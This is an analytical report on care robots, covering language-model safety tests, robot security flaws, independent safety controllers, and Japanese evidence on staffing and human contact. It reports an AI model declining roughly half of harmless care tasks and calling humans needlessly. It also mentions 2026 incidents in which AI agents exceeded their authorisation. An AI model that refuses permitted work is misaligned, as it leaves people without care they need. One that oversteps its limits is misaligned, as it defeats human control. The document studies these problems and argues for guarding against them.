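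The best models almost never went ahead with a harmful goal. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and GPT-6 Astra did in at most about 1 per cent of cases. But Claude failed to simply proceed with 49 per cent of the harmless tasks in single images and 42 per cent in sequences. A care robot this cautious could keep someone waiting for a glass of water.

Both models also had trouble acting on a risk they had recognised. When a sequence called for precautions and GPT-6 Astra correctly identified both the response and the danger, it still proposed inadequate handling 27.1 per cent of the time. Claude called a human for 22.2 per cent of the problems it could have fixed itself, and failed to call one in about 9 per cent of the cases that needed one. Training a small model on safety examples stopped it from attempting repairs when it needed a human, but raised its rate of unnecessary calls, which a night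 nurse would have to answer, from 7.1 to 55.6 per cent.

The images came from AI-generated video, so the scores don't predict how often a real robot would injure someone. But the answer key seems reasonably sound. When three other experts labelled a sample of 320 situations, the response most of them chose matched the key more than 90 per cent of the time. Claude's choice matched the key about 72 per cent of the time.

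### What an intruder could reach

The fleet calculation is much less reassuring when there is an intruder, because someone who wants to cause harm doesn't have to wait for a one-in-a-million fault. This danger has been known since at least 2009, when a University of Washington study showed that outsiders could compromise household robots over the internet, according to Mint's *House robots are coming—and they will be dangerously cute*.

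Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* describes a software engineer, Sammy Azdoufal, who wanted to steer his DJI vacuum cleaner with a game controller. He found that he could also access the live cameras, microphones and floor plans of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries. In February 2026, DJI fixed the weakness within days by sending two automatic updates over the same network that had exposed the homes.

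Companion robots can expose what lonely people tell them. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be the company's entire active fleet, and that the robots could also be taken over remotely.

Humanoid robots add the danger of physical force. *Los robots humanoides usados por las fuerzas de seguridad* (Piacente, 2026) describes an audit of the Unitree G1, which sent data about its status to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The auditors said Unitree stopped replying after an initial exchange. *Serious security flaw in humanoid robots could lead to a “machine uprising”* (Fakti.bg) reports that another researcher later found that an intruder could access the robot's motors, cameras and sensors, and that an attack could spread to other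 robots nearby. This time, Unitree paid the researcher $5,000 and began to issue updates. The San Diego team used the same model to operate on pigs, so a hospital that copied them would have to treat the robot's security as part of surgical safety.

Hospital robots have had security weaknesses too. In 2022, the security company Cynerio reported that intruders could have steered Aethon's TUG robots, which deliver medicines and linen, and looked through their cameras. Aethon issued software updates. In 2015, Tamara Bonaci and colleagues at the University of Washington showed that an attacker could distort an operator's commands to the Raven II, a research robot for telesurgery, or repeatedly stop the robot. This is another reason to let the bedside surgeon disconnect the distant one, although it doesn't show that the da Vinci has the same weaknesses.

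People found and reported the flaws in these cases, so the evidence shows what an attacker could reach, not how often attackers hurt anyone. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026), a December round-up, describes the practical risk to most British households as small, although some of the flaws it lists still have no fix. Research offers limited help because, as Sárosi found, fewer studies of humanoid safety deal with cybersecurity than with physical safety.

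Piacente reports that the G1's auditors advised buyers to keep such robots off critical networks, limit what the robots can do and require a digital signature on updates. A signature lets the robot reject an intruder's update, but not a faulty one signed by its maker.

### Strangers who help from a distance

A robot maker's own staff can sometimes see into a home through the robot. When 1X began taking orders for its NEO household humanoid in October 2025, it said its staff could guide the robot remotely through chores it had not learned. It said owners would approve each session and could blur people in the picture and mark areas off limits. These protections are useful, but someone with dementia may approve a session without understanding that a person is watching.

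People can also see a robot's pictures after it has finished working. In 2022, *MIT Technology Review* reported that images from test versions of iRobot's Roomba vacuum, including one of a woman on the toilet, had reached social media through workers who labelled them to train software. iRobot said the people in the test homes had agreed to data collection, but they probably didn't expect such a picture to be posted online. A care robot is far more likely than a vacuum cleaner to record someone undressed.

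Remote operators can still make a robot safer, because a person may understand a problem that the model doesn't. But a large fleet would need many operators. Suppose each of the 100,000 robots asks for help once in its ten-hour day, and each request takes five minutes. If the requests arrive evenly, they will keep about 830 operators busy, each of whom will see inside about 120 homes a day.

If a faulty update makes every robot request help at once, the operators will need ten hours to respond to them all. Human backup that works well for separate faults can therefore fail when many robots have the same fault. Someone hanging in a sling can't wait ten hours, so each robot needs a safe state it can reach without an operator.

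### Can a simple controller contain an unreliable planner?

Engineers may not need a perfectly reliable language model if a simpler system can stop it from doing harm. IMPO's *Popular AI Models Aren’t Ready to Safely Power Robots* reports that researchers warn against using language models as the only systems controlling caregiving robots. In 2001, the computer scientist Lui Sha described a suitable arrangement, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, well-tested one takes over if the system approaches an unsafe condition. In a care robot, the simple controller could enforce limits on speed and contact force, regardless of the language model's commands.

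A narrow controller is much easier to test than a language model. To be reasonably confident that a robot commits fewer than one harmful fault per million hours, researchers need about three million hours of operation without one. With 300 robots working ten hours a day, that takes 1,000 days. The maker will probably have replaced the language model long before then, and the new model would need its own test. A narrow controller can stay the same when the language model changes, so its certificate can remain valid.

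Two imperfect systems can also be very safe together, but the controller needs its own sensors. Suppose the planner orders a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the controller fails to stop one in 1,000 of these. If their failures are independent, a dangerous movement gets through once in a million hours, or once a day across the fleet. If both rely on the same camera, and neither detects a hand under a blanket in one of every 100 dangerous orders, about eleven dangerous movements get through each day.

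The controller also needs protection from the network. If an intruder who takes over the planner can also rewrite the controller's limits, the controller no longer protects anyone. Keeping it on a separate chip that doesn't accept remote updates would prevent this, but a technician would then have to visit every robot to fix a mistake in the controller.

The 2026 incidents in which AI agents did more than they were authorised to do show that instructions alone may not keep a model within its limits, so a care robot needs barriers its planner can't change. Those agents were not running robots, so the incidents are not evidence of how often a care robot's planner would do something similar.

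A limit on speed and force would still not prevent much of the harm in Nakao and Takemoto's test. It could stop a robot from shoving a patient out of bed, but not from ignoring an alarm, giving her another patient's medicine or displaying her records on a television. Other narrow barriers could prevent some of these harms. A medicine drawer could open only after a scanner matched the drug to the patient's wristband, and an alarm could go directly to a nurse. Robots should be unable to adjust life support unless their work requires it.

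These barriers suit a robot with a few well-defined jobs. A general household robot is harder to contain, because the same movement can be helpful or harmful depending on what someone wants. For example, a robot that moves a wheelchair into the corner could be tidying up or trapping the woman who uses it, and speed limits and scanners can't detect the difference. The robot has to ask her, or someone who knows her if she can't answer.

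## Whether care robots take away jobs

The person who knows a resident well enough to tell a robot whether she wants her wheelchair moved is often a care worker. That worker may also wonder whether the robot will cost her the job. Her worry rests on an argument with three premises:

1. Robots take over tasks that care workers do now.
2. When there is less for people to do, care homes employ fewer people.
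3. Workers who lose these jobs end up worse off.
4. So care robots harm care workers' livelihoods.

The first premise is already partly true. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Iizuka and colleagues, 2026) cites a Japanese government survey in which 32 per cent of workers who had used monitoring robots said the robots reduced their visits to residents' rooms. The second and third premises are much less certain.

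### Why fewer tasks needn't mean fewer jobs

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo treat work as a set of tasks that a person or a machine can do. In their model, automation affects employment in three ways. It *displaces* people from the tasks that machines take over. It raises *productivity*, so an organisation may provide more of its service and need more people for the remaining tasks. It can also create *new tasks*, such as charging a robot or answering its alarms.

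Suppose robots take over a share *d* of the human work that each resident needs, create new work equal to a share *n*, and allow the total amount of care to grow by a share *g*. The hours of human work are then multiplied by

(1 − *d* + *n*)(1 + *g*)

If robots take over 10 per cent of the work, create new work equal to 3 per cent and let care grow by 5 per cent, staff hours fall by about 2 per cent (0.93 × 1.05 ≈ 0.98). Care would have to grow by about 7.5 per cent for hours to stay the same.

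Evidence from factories is mixed. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that industrial robots reduced employment and wages in the United States, but Chung and Lee, who used the same approach, found that the effect on local jobs eventually became positive. In Spain, Koch and colleagues found that manufacturers with robots created jobs on balance, while labour's share of their costs fell. Nursing homes differ from factories because they can't easily sell more when they become more efficient. Japan's long-stay homes are about 97 per cent full, so they can expand only by building rooms or giving each resident more care, but the number of people who need care is growing.

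### How big the shortage is

Japan's health ministry projects that the country will need 2.72 million care workers in 2040, about 570,000 more than the roughly 2.15 million it had in 2022. Robots would have to save about 21 per cent of all care work before Japan needed fewer care workers in 2040 than it had in 2022. If they saved 10 per cent, Japan would still need about 300,000 more workers than in 2022.

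Other rich countries face a similar problem. In *Who Cares?* (2020), the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counted about five long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 and over in its member countries. It estimated that they would need 13.5 million more workers by 2040 just to keep that ratio.

Mass unemployment among care workers is unlikely given these projections, but robots could still hold down their pay. A shortage of workers depends partly on pay. Japanese care workers earned an average of 965 yen an hour in 2017, only 7 per cent more than the average minimum wage of 902 yen, and employers advertised about twice as many jobs per applicant as in the economy as a whole. Employers who can't fill posts would normally have to offer more. If a bed sensor lets a home manage without the missing worker, the existing staff may miss out on a pay rise, even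 though nobody loses a job. It is hard to say how large that rise would have been, because the government sets the price of care and so limits what homes can afford.

### More staff in homes with robots

Eggleston and colleagues published the most detailed test of the second premise in *Health Affairs Review* in August 2026. They used a 2017 survey of 857 Japanese nursing homes, which employed 42 care workers and eight nurses on average. Of these homes, 26 per cent had at least one robot. In the previous year's survey, the figure was 17.6 per cent. Most of the robots were simple:

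| Type of robot | Share of homes that had one |
|---|---|
| Monitoring, such as a sensor that detects when someone leaves bed | 14.9% |
| Transfer aid, either worn by a care worker or free-standing | 7.7% |
| Mobility, including help with toileting and bathing | 5.3% |
| Communication | 2.8% |

Homes with robots employed 47.7 care workers on average, compared with 40.4 in homes without robots. But homes with robots had more residents with severe needs, and a larger share of these homes were trying to keep staff by improving wages (59 per cent, compared with 45 per cent). Once the researchers allowed for such differences, homes with robots had only about 4 per cent more care workers, a difference that could be due to chance.

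Even this adjusted comparison could mislead. If homes buy robots because they can't find staff, homes with robots will tend to have fewer staff even if the robots didn't cause the shortage. If well-run homes attract more workers and also tend to buy new equipment, robots could seem to increase staffing even if they don't. The researchers therefore used subsidies as an *instrumental variable*, something that leads homes to buy robots but otherwise has no effect on how many people they employ. From 2015, Japan's prefectures could use central government money to help homes buy robots, and by 2017 their plans ranged from no subsidised robots to more than one per home.

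According to the study's estimates, if one prefecture planned half a robot more per home than another, about 21 more homes in every 100 would have robots, and homes would employ about 6 per cent more care workers on average. If the subsidies affected staffing only through robots, those 21 homes must account for the whole difference, so each must have about 28 per cent more care workers (6 divided by 0.21 is roughly 28).

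The next table compares the two methods. "Unclear" means that the difference fails the usual statistical test, so it could be chance.

| Staff in homes with robots | Plain comparison | Using subsidies |
|---|---|---|
| All care workers | 4% more (unclear) | 28% more |
| All nurses | 7% more | 39% more |
| All employees | 6% more (unclear) | 26% more |
| Regular care workers | 3% more (unclear) | 8% fewer (unclear) |
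| Non-regular care workers | 8% more (unclear) | About twice as many |
| Non-regular nurses | 4% more (unclear) | 78% more |

All of the increase was among *non-regular workers*, who have part-time, temporary or otherwise flexible contracts with fewer benefits.

### Why 28 per cent is probably too high

Adding 28 per cent to an average home's 42 care workers means about twelve more people. It seems unlikely that a home would hire a dozen care workers because it received at most 100,000 yen towards a bed sensor. The estimate for non-regular care workers is even less plausible. Eggleston and colleagues describe it as roughly a doubling, but they measured staff on a logarithmic scale, so their figure of 1.06 strictly means that the number almost tripled, from about 12 to 35.

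The subsidies may also fail the requirement that they affect staffing only through robots. According to the study's appendix, municipalities drew up their plans after asking nursing homes how many robots they intended to adopt. In an area where many homes were about to expand, the expansion could therefore have led both to requests for more robots and to more hiring. The method divides by 0.21, which multiplies any such error almost fivefold. If half of the 6 per cent difference came from expansion, the effect of robots would be 14 per cent instead of 28.

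The researchers partly address this problem. They found no noticeable difference in labour market conditions between prefectures with and without subsidies, and they allowed for other grants that prefectures gave to homes. Their results were also similar when they used the 2016 plans instead, but that check doesn't remove the problem if homes' own intentions shaped the plans in both years.

The study can't rule out a loss of regular jobs either. It found an estimated 8 per cent fewer regular care workers, with a margin of error from about 27 per cent fewer to 17 per cent more. A home could have replaced some permanent staff with a larger number of part-timers, which would still have raised the total.

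The survey also counted care workers, not the hours they worked. Suppose a home employs 30 regular care workers and 12 part-timers who each work 20 hours a week. If it replaces the part-timers with 24 people who each work ten hours, it has 29 per cent more care workers but provides no more hours of care. Eggleston and colleagues acknowledge that the effect on full-time-equivalent staffing may be neutral. Their university's Shorenstein Asia-Pacific Research Center was less cautious when it publicised the study. Its *Robots Ease Elder Care Shortages Without Displacing Workers or Diminishing Care Quality* credits them with being able to "confidently isolate" the effect of robots.

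All the homes were non-profit and the government set their prices, so managers couldn't pay savings on staff to shareholders or use them to undercut rivals. For-profit chains, which are much more common in the United States, have more reason to cut jobs when robots save time. Japan's staffing rules don't explain the result, though. They required one nurse or care worker for every three residents, while the long-stay homes averaged one for every 1.2, so most could have legally cut staff but didn't. Japan has since relaxed some of these rules for homes that use monitoring technology, which could change what managers do.

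The researchers couldn't repeat the analysis for 2018, because subsidies had spread to so many prefectures that too little variation remained. Their estimates therefore apply to an early period and to simple machines.

### A second study and a warning about falls

*Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (Lee, Iizuka and Eggleston, 2024; published in *Labour Economics* in 2025) covers a later period. It uses surveys of Japanese nursing homes from early 2020 and 2022, which asked how much of each task robots performed. Robots did a growing share of the tasks they were designed for, which supports the first premise of the displacement argument. Care workers shifted their effort towards what the researchers call "human touch" tasks.

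Employment rose only slightly with robot use. In a summary for the Cato Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, the researchers report that a 10 per cent increase in robots was associated with a 0.24 per cent increase in employees. Doubling the number of monitoring robots, from an average of 7.7 per home, was associated with about 3 per cent more caregivers, or 1.2 people. That is far less than the dozen in the earlier study and close to the result of that study's plain comparison. A small increase is therefore more believable, although the two teams overlap, so their studies don't independently confirm each other.

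*Robot Adoption in Nursing Homes Is Positively Correlated With Productivity* (2024), from ITIF, another American think tank, gives further figures from the same surveys. Pressure ulcers, which develop when people lie in one position for too long, were 26 per cent less common in homes with robots. These homes had 3 per cent fewer full-time care workers, even though they employed more care workers and nurses overall. If that figure is right, some homes were replacing full-time posts with part-time ones, which the first study could neither show nor rule out.

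Lee and colleagues also found that homes restrained residents less often when they used robots, especially monitoring robots. But homes with mobility robots had more falls. ITIF reports 7 per cent fewer falls at night with robots in general, so different robots may have opposite effects. A sensor can alert a night worker when an unsteady resident gets up, while a walking aid may encourage that resident to get up more often.

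Residents may fall more often with the robot even if it makes walking safer, because they may walk more. If a resident walks twice as much and falls 25 per cent less often per hour of walking, she will have 50 per cent more falls overall. She may think the extra walking is worth the extra falls, but a broken hip could leave her unable to walk. A home should therefore record how much residents walk as well as how often they fall.

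All these results are associations, because nobody assigned robots to homes at random. A home that opened a new wing would hire staff and buy sensors for the extra beds, so the sensors would appear to create jobs. A new manager might buy robots and also insist that staff turn bedridden residents more often. Surveying the same homes twice helps with differences between homes that don't change, such as location, but not with changes that happen together. The period between the surveys included the worst of the COVID-19 pandemic, when staffing and residents' daily lives changed for many other reasons.

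### Better jobs or worse ones

Workers who keep their jobs can still be worse off. *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka, 2021), an earlier version of the first study, estimated that robots lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses by about 22 per cent. A typical nurse in the survey earned around 330,000 yen a month, so she would lose about 73,000 yen. The share of revenue that homes spent on wages fell by 7.7 percentage points. Care workers' pay did not clearly change, perhaps because it was already close to the minimum wage.

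The researchers suggest that nurses earned less because monitoring robots let them work fewer night shifts, or because more of them chose part-time hours. Many nurses would gladly give up some pay for fewer nights, but a nurse who worked the same nights for less money would be worse off. Without data on hours, nobody can tell which happened. The pay estimates also relied on the subsidies, so they have the same weaknesses as the staffing estimates. A plain comparison showed no difference in nurses' monthly pay, and the main tables of the 2026 working paper omit the pay estimates. The estimates justify collecting better data on pay, but they are not good evidence that robots reduce it.

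Flexible contracts suit some people. In the same survey, more than 60 per cent of non-regular nurses and care workers in long-stay homes did not want to become regular employees. Someone who looks after children in the afternoon may prefer a morning job to a full-time one. But a home can end a temporary contract more easily, so the workers whose numbers grew with the first robots could be the first to lose their jobs when better robots arrive.

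Robots more clearly benefit workers' backs. In a Japanese government survey, 14.3 per cent of people who had left care jobs gave lower back pain as a reason. Eggleston and colleagues surveyed more than 700 nursing home managers in January 2020, and about 86 per cent agreed that wearable transfer robots reduced workers' physical burden, while 88 per cent said the same of free-standing ones. Managers don't do most of the lifting, and some were judging robots they had bought, but their answers are consistent with what a machine that takes weight off workers should do.

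If robots make care work less painful, staff may stay longer. Using the subsidies, Eggleston and colleagues estimated that robots made managers 26 percentage points less likely to report a problem with keeping staff. Only about a third of managers reported such a problem, so this estimate would mean that robots eliminated most of these problems. In a plain comparison of homes with and without robots, the difference was less than two points. Lee and colleagues also found that fewer workers left as homes adopted more robots, so some improvement is plausible, but probably not such a large one.

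Migrant carers could lose job opportunities if homes bought robots instead of recruiting abroad. In the 2017 survey, though, 21 per cent of homes with robots employed foreign workers, compared with 14 per cent of the others, and homes with robots were also more likely to plan to hire them. Homes that are short of staff probably try both. The subsidy method showed no clear effect of robots on the employment of foreign workers. Many foreign nurses who qualified in Japan later left because of the language, the workplace culture or the working conditions, and a lifting aid can help only with the working conditions.

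The third premise of the displacement argument is weakest where workers are scarce. A Japanese care worker who loses her job can probably find another quickly, but the new job may pay little more than the minimum wage and lack her old contract's benefits. A surgeon who hands work to a robot may lose skill, but has far more bargaining power than the care worker.

### What care workers and unions say

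Many care workers want help with heavy work but also fear for their jobs. Londoño and colleagues found that the caregivers they surveyed mostly liked care robots, but some worried that the robots would displace workers.

Samantha Howe, of the European Federation of Public Service Unions, and the researcher Karol Florek are more sceptical in Social Europe's *Robots in social care*. They argue that low pay and poor conditions cause the shortage of carers, so replacing labour with machines won't fix it. In Japan, they write, robots have moved workers from caring for people to supervising machines, often at much greater expense. They cite a survey of 3,800 Finnish care workers, who were most willing to accept robots for tasks that don't involve direct care and least willing for those that involve touch.

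Howe and Florek support some technology. They say shared digital records and less paperwork have helped Japanese care more than robots have, and they want care workers to set research priorities. A union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, but its members also know how long it takes to fetch a machine and position a frightened person in it. In a government trial in 40 Japanese homes, care workers also said that free-standing transfer robots took time to use, although they thought the robots improved safety and communication.

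Complaints that care robots create extra work weaken the argument that they displace workers, at least for now. If a lifting machine takes more work to set up and supervise than it saves, it is a poor purchase, but it doesn't threaten anyone's job. In the task model, the new tasks it creates outweigh the ones it takes over. The threat grows as robots improve, so workers can't conclude from today's clumsy machines that their jobs are safe.

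### If a robot could do the whole transfer

Moving residents between bed, chair, toilet and bath is the hardest test of whether care robots take away jobs, because it takes up so much of care workers' time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40 of a home's residents each need six transfers a day, and that each transfer takes two workers five minutes. Transfers would then take 40 hours of staff time a day.

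| Who carries out the transfer | Minutes each | Staff hours per day |
|---|---|---|
| Two workers | 5 | 40 |
| A robot, with one worker beside it | 5 | 20 |
| A slower robot, with one worker beside it | 10 | 40 |
| A robot alone | Any | 0 |

If each transfer took two workers, transfers would take up the equivalent of five eight-hour shifts a day, or about 22 per cent of care workers' time if the home's 42 care workers averaged 30 hours a week. If robots saved the same share of work across all Japanese care, including home helpers, the country would need about 2.1 million care workers in 2040, roughly as many as it had in 2022. Even robots that did every transfer alone would therefore mostly cancel out the expected growth in jobs. In a country that was ageing more slowly, they could reduce the number of jobs.

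Saving staff time also doesn't always let a home employ fewer people. Transfers take place throughout the day, and saving five minutes at seven o'clock and another five at nine doesn't remove a shift. Somebody has to be in the building at night even if nobody needs lifting.

The largest time saving in the table requires the home to leave a resident alone while a robot holds her. If a worker stays beside the robot, it saves half as much time, or none if it is slow. The hours a manager would most like to cut are therefore those when a worker could notice that a strap has slipped.

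## How staffing cuts affect supervision and human contact

Whether a worker stays beside a lifting robot affects both residents' safety and care workers' jobs. The following argument joins the two fears:

1. Care workers notice when a robot goes wrong, and step in.
2. With fewer workers, more of the robot's mistakes go unnoticed or wait too long for help.
3. Homes pay for robots by cutting staff.
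4. So homes that buy robots weaken human control over them.

Human supervision makes a care robot safer only when a care worker has time to step in, for example if she sees a loose strap before a lift begins. Japanese care homes with robots have so far generally employed about as many people as other homes, or slightly more. But homes still have a financial incentive to replace staff with robots. Twenty Resyone beds, at about 900,000 yen each, cost as much as nine care workers on 965 yen an hour earn in a year.

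### What the second worker was doing

Lifting a heavy resident often takes two workers, but one can do it with a lifting machine. Japan's health ministry describes trials of this in *テクノロジー活用等による生産性向上の取組に係る効果検証について* (2023). Staff who had lifted residents in pairs did it alone with a free-standing machine. In other homes, small workers had needed a colleague's help with large residents to prevent accidents, but could lift them alone when wearing a powered suit.

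The machines did not save time. With the suits, each worker spent 32.4 minutes a day moving and repositioning residents, up from 31.7, and another 6.2 minutes putting the suit on and taking it off. With the free-standing machines, the time spent moving and repositioning residents barely changed by day and rose slightly at night. In both trials, slightly fewer workers had moderate or severe back pain in the morning, which is a good reason to use the machines but does not justify employing fewer people.

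When two workers lift a resident, the second can also watch the resident's face, keep a trailing foot away from a wheel and tell her colleague to stop. A machine that does her share of the lifting doesn't provide this second view of the resident, so a home could still require two people for residents who can't say that something hurts.

For his book *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), the anthropologist James Wright observed staff at a Japanese nursing home trying out three robots: Hug, a lifting robot; Paro, a robotic seal; and Pepper, a talking humanoid that led exercises. The robots needed a lot of attention from staff, who had to move them around, start them, clean them, repeatedly explain them to residents, watch them in use and put them away. Staff gave up on Hug after a few days, partly because wheeling it from room to room took too long. Pepper needed a care worker beside it to copy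 its movements so that residents would join in. One resident tried to pull off Paro's fur, and another became so attached to it that she refused to eat or go to bed without it.

Wright studied 2010s machines in one home, so newer robots may need less tending. But his account supports the first premise well, because the staff dealt with problems the engineers had not planned for.

### How many robots one person can supervise

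The minutes of each hour that a supervisor spends helping robots are

*robots × interventions per robot per hour × minutes per intervention*

As an invented example, suppose each robot needs help 1.5 times an hour and each intervention takes three minutes. If calls for help come at random, the chance that the supervisor is busy when a new call comes in equals the share of the hour that she is busy.

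| Robots | Minutes of work per hour | Chance that a call finds her busy |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 30% |
| 8 | 36 | 60% |
| 12 | 54 | 90% |
| 20 | 90 | Impossible to keep up |

A worker supervising eight robots has 24 minutes an hour left for other work. But the robots' calls for help overlap, so each waits just over two minutes on average before she can start on it. That delay hardly matters when a delivery robot is stuck behind a trolley, but it is serious when a resident is hanging in a half-fastened sling.

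A second worker helps more than you would expect from the average workload. If two people share the eight robots, both are busy for only about 14 per cent of calls. Removing one of them halves the wages but makes it about four times as likely that nobody is free when a call comes in.

If each robot also raises 1.5 false alarms an hour, and each alarm takes a minute to check, the lone supervisor of eight robots is busy for 48 minutes an hour and the average wait rises to five minutes.

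How often machines need a person's attention varies widely. In Nanavati and colleagues' trial of a feeding robot, researchers stepped in once during one person's meal and ten times during another's. Barbara Drew and colleagues (2014) counted the alarms from patient monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco. Each bed produced 187 audible alarms a day, or about eight an hour, and 89 per cent of the heart rhythm alarms that the researchers checked were false. A care home's bed sensors should sound much less often. The health ministry's 2023 results give minutes of work instead of numbers of alarms, but some workers told the ministry anonymously that they now also had to silence sensors, and that they found it stressful when notifications cut out. A home could count its own alarms for a few weeks before deciding how many people it needs at night.

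### Whether sensors let fewer people notice more

Supporters of monitoring technology dispute the second premise, arguing that sensors allow fewer people to notice more. A worker on her rounds sees each resident for a few seconds an hour, while a sensor under the mattress measures breathing and movement all night.

Shizuoka city's *介護現場DX推進事業 業務報告資料* describes a home that had just bought such sensors. About one resident a year died suddenly, and staff wanted to find out sooner. They also wanted to stop waking people by leaning over them to check their breathing. In the city's example of how to use the sensors, staff make rounds every two hours instead of every hour. They still check some residents every hour, including those who are dying, feverish, restless or likely to fall, and those who have had an accident that day.

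Replacing some rounds with sensors can be worthwhile. With hourly rounds, a worker discovers a silent emergency after 30 minutes on average, and with two-hourly rounds, after 60. If a sensor raises the alarm within a minute, it needs to catch only about half of these emergencies to bring the average back to 30 minutes. If it catches nine in ten, the average falls to about seven minutes. But a resident whose emergency the sensor misses may now wait up to two hours instead of one, so the exceptions in Shizuoka's example matter.

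Noticing a danger doesn't always let someone prevent it. A nurse at the far end of a corridor, for example, often can't reach a patient before he falls. Ronald Shorr and colleagues (2012) ran a trial in 16 nursing units of a US hospital, in which some units greatly increased their use of alarms that sound when a patient leaves the bed. Patients in those units fell about as often as patients in the other units.

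A sensor also detects only what its makers designed it to detect. A worker who opens the door may notice a bruise, an untouched drink or a robot parked in front of the bathroom.

### Japan's relaxed staffing rules

Japan has begun to let care homes replace some staff with sensors. The health ministry describes the main change in *特定施設等における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化等について* (2025). Fee-paying homes that provide care normally need the equivalent of one full-time nurse or care worker for every three residents who need care. Since 2024, homes that meet certain conditions have needed only 0.9. A home with 60 such residents could go from 20 full-time workers to 18. If each works 40 hours a week, the average number in the building at any one time falls from 4.8 to 4.3.

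The table adds two rules for night staff, from *介護老人保健施設等における見守り機器等を導入した場合の夜間における人員配置基準の緩和* and the ministry's *介護ロボットの活用の促進*.

| What the rule covers | Ordinary requirement | With monitoring technology |
|---|---|---|
| Nurses and care workers in fee-paying homes | 1 for every 3 residents | 0.9 for every 3 residents |
| Night staff in health facilities for old people, which prepare them to go home | 2 | 1.6, with at least 1 always present |
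| Additional night staff that earn special nursing homes a bonus | 1 | 0.9, if 15% of residents have a sensor |

A requirement for 1.6 people is an average, so a facility could have two people for 60 per cent of the night and one for the rest. When only one worker is on duty, they can't answer a resident's alarm while helping another resident in the toilet.

The night rule lets a facility cut staff by 20 per cent, which seems large for the time that sensors save. The ministry fitted a curve to results from 111 homes and estimated that care and rounds take about 279 minutes a night without sensors and 246 minutes with a sensor for every resident. The 33 minutes saved are about 5.5 per cent of a ten-hour shift. In later trials, which the ministry ran up to the 2024 financial year, the time spent on care and rounds did not fall in about 30 per cent of 152 homes.

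A home must meet strict conditions before it can use the 0.9 rule. The ministry's notice, *生産性向上に先進的に取り組む特定施設等に係る人員配置基準の留意点について* (2024), requires it to put a sensor in every room, with the consent of the resident or family, give every care worker on duty a headset or similar device, and use software for its care records. The home must then try the new arrangement for at least three months while keeping its normal number of staff, some of whom wait in the building without working. This is a sensible way to test a cut, because those waiting can help at once if the smaller team can't cope.

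Afterwards, the home compares its figures from before and after the trial. Care workers must be spending a larger share of their time on direct care and working shorter hours, with no increase in their stress and no decline in the residents' wellbeing. A committee that includes care workers has to review accidents and near misses involving the devices, but the notice sets no limit on accidents or missed alarms and doesn't require a worker to be able to reach a resident within a certain time. On-call emergency staff should arrive in about 30 minutes, which is far too long for someone who is choking.

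The test of direct care also has a loophole, because a home can raise that share by cutting *spare time*, when workers are free to respond to something sudden. This may have happened in three of the homes the ministry followed. From one year to the next, direct care rose from 209.3 to 232.3 minutes of each eight-hour shift, and spare time fell from 36.6 to 22.9 minutes. Workers can interrupt other tasks to answer an alarm, but 22.9 minutes a shift is less than three minutes an hour, and one robot at the invented rates would take up four and a half minutes an hour.

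Only nine homes, belonging to three companies, had adopted the relaxed rule by the end of November 2025, according to the ministry. Fee-paying homes averaged one worker for every 2.6 residents in 2023, so most could already have employed fewer people without it. The government's target for 2040 is a 33.2 per cent change in staffing levels from 2023. This most likely means a third more residents per worker, since the same plan includes a target for the most advanced homes to cut working time by a quarter. Fee-paying homes would then have about 3.5 residents per worker, more than even the relaxed rule allows.

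SOMPO Care, a care company, started this process by proposing lower staffing to a government panel in December 2021, according to the Cabinet Office's *高齢者施設における人員配置基準の特例的な柔軟化に関する検討状況* (2023). Twelve of its homes later took part in the ministry's trials. The ministry's *介護現場の生産性向上の推進（改定の方向性）* (2023) summarises differing views from members of an advisory committee. One view was that the night rules should be loosened further. Another was that problems and accidents would appear as the technology spread, and that these needed checking as well as the benefits. In April 2026, Mitsubishi Research Institute's *効果測定事業・参加事業所の募集* (2026) invited homes to join further trials, including some of lifting and bathing machines. Those trials could record how many alarms staff answered, how long each took and what they missed.

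### The argument about human contact

Staff who are too busy to supervise a robot are usually also too busy to talk to the people in their care. In *In the Hands of Machines?* (2006), Robert and Linda Sparrow argue that robots would leave old people with less human company. Much of the human contact people have in care happens during practical tasks, such as a conversation with the person who cleans the room, so replacing the cleaner with a robot also removes the conversation. The Sparrows think a robot companion can't make up for this, because it has no concern for the person, and someone who takes comfort from its apparent affection is mistaken about what it is. They also doubt that an industry under pressure to save money would keep staff on just to provide company.

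Amanda and Noel Sharkey list reduced human contact first among six ethical concerns in *Granny and the Robots* (2012). The others include people feeling like objects, losing privacy and losing control over their lives. The Sharkeys also think that careful use of robots could make old people less dependent and help some of them see other people more often.

Supporters reply that robots free staff from chores to spend more time with residents. The Japanese trials allow a rough test of this claim. Workers did spend more of each shift on direct care, but most of the homes also had more residents per worker. The last column, calculated from the ministry's figures, divides direct care time by residents per worker to show how the care each resident received changed.

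| Homes in the 2024 trials | Direct care per eight-hour shift | Residents per worker | Direct care per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three fee-paying homes, second year | 209 to 232 minutes | 2.80 to 2.98 | Up 4% |
| Six fee-paying homes, first year | 234 to 251 minutes | 2.66 to 2.91 | Down 2% |
| One special nursing home | 258 to 277 minutes | 2.70 to 3.00 | Down 3% |

The calculation is crude, because the staffing figures include nurses and the two sets of figures don't always cover the same months. But it suggests that the extra care per shift mostly made up for having fewer workers, leaving residents with no clear gain or loss in care.

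The same pattern appeared on a larger scale in SOMPO Care's homes. During the day, the share of care workers' time spent on direct care rose from 43 to 49 per cent. However, their total work on direct and indirect care fell from 98 to 76 per cent of what all staff had done before. These rounded figures imply that the total amount of direct care fell by about 8 per cent. Support staff took over most of the chores, so the whole team's work fell only to 94 per cent of its earlier level. Much of the apparent saving therefore came from moving tasks to support staff, whom the company had drawn from its own care workers for the trial.

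Residents may still have been better off. Care workers used some of the time they saved to take people for walks and talk to them, and residents' wellbeing scores tended to rise. Minutes of direct care don't measure how kind or unhurried the care was, and some people would rather eat or wash with nobody watching. A home that wants to show that staff spend the saved time with residents should count the minutes each resident spends with someone, including time spent talking.

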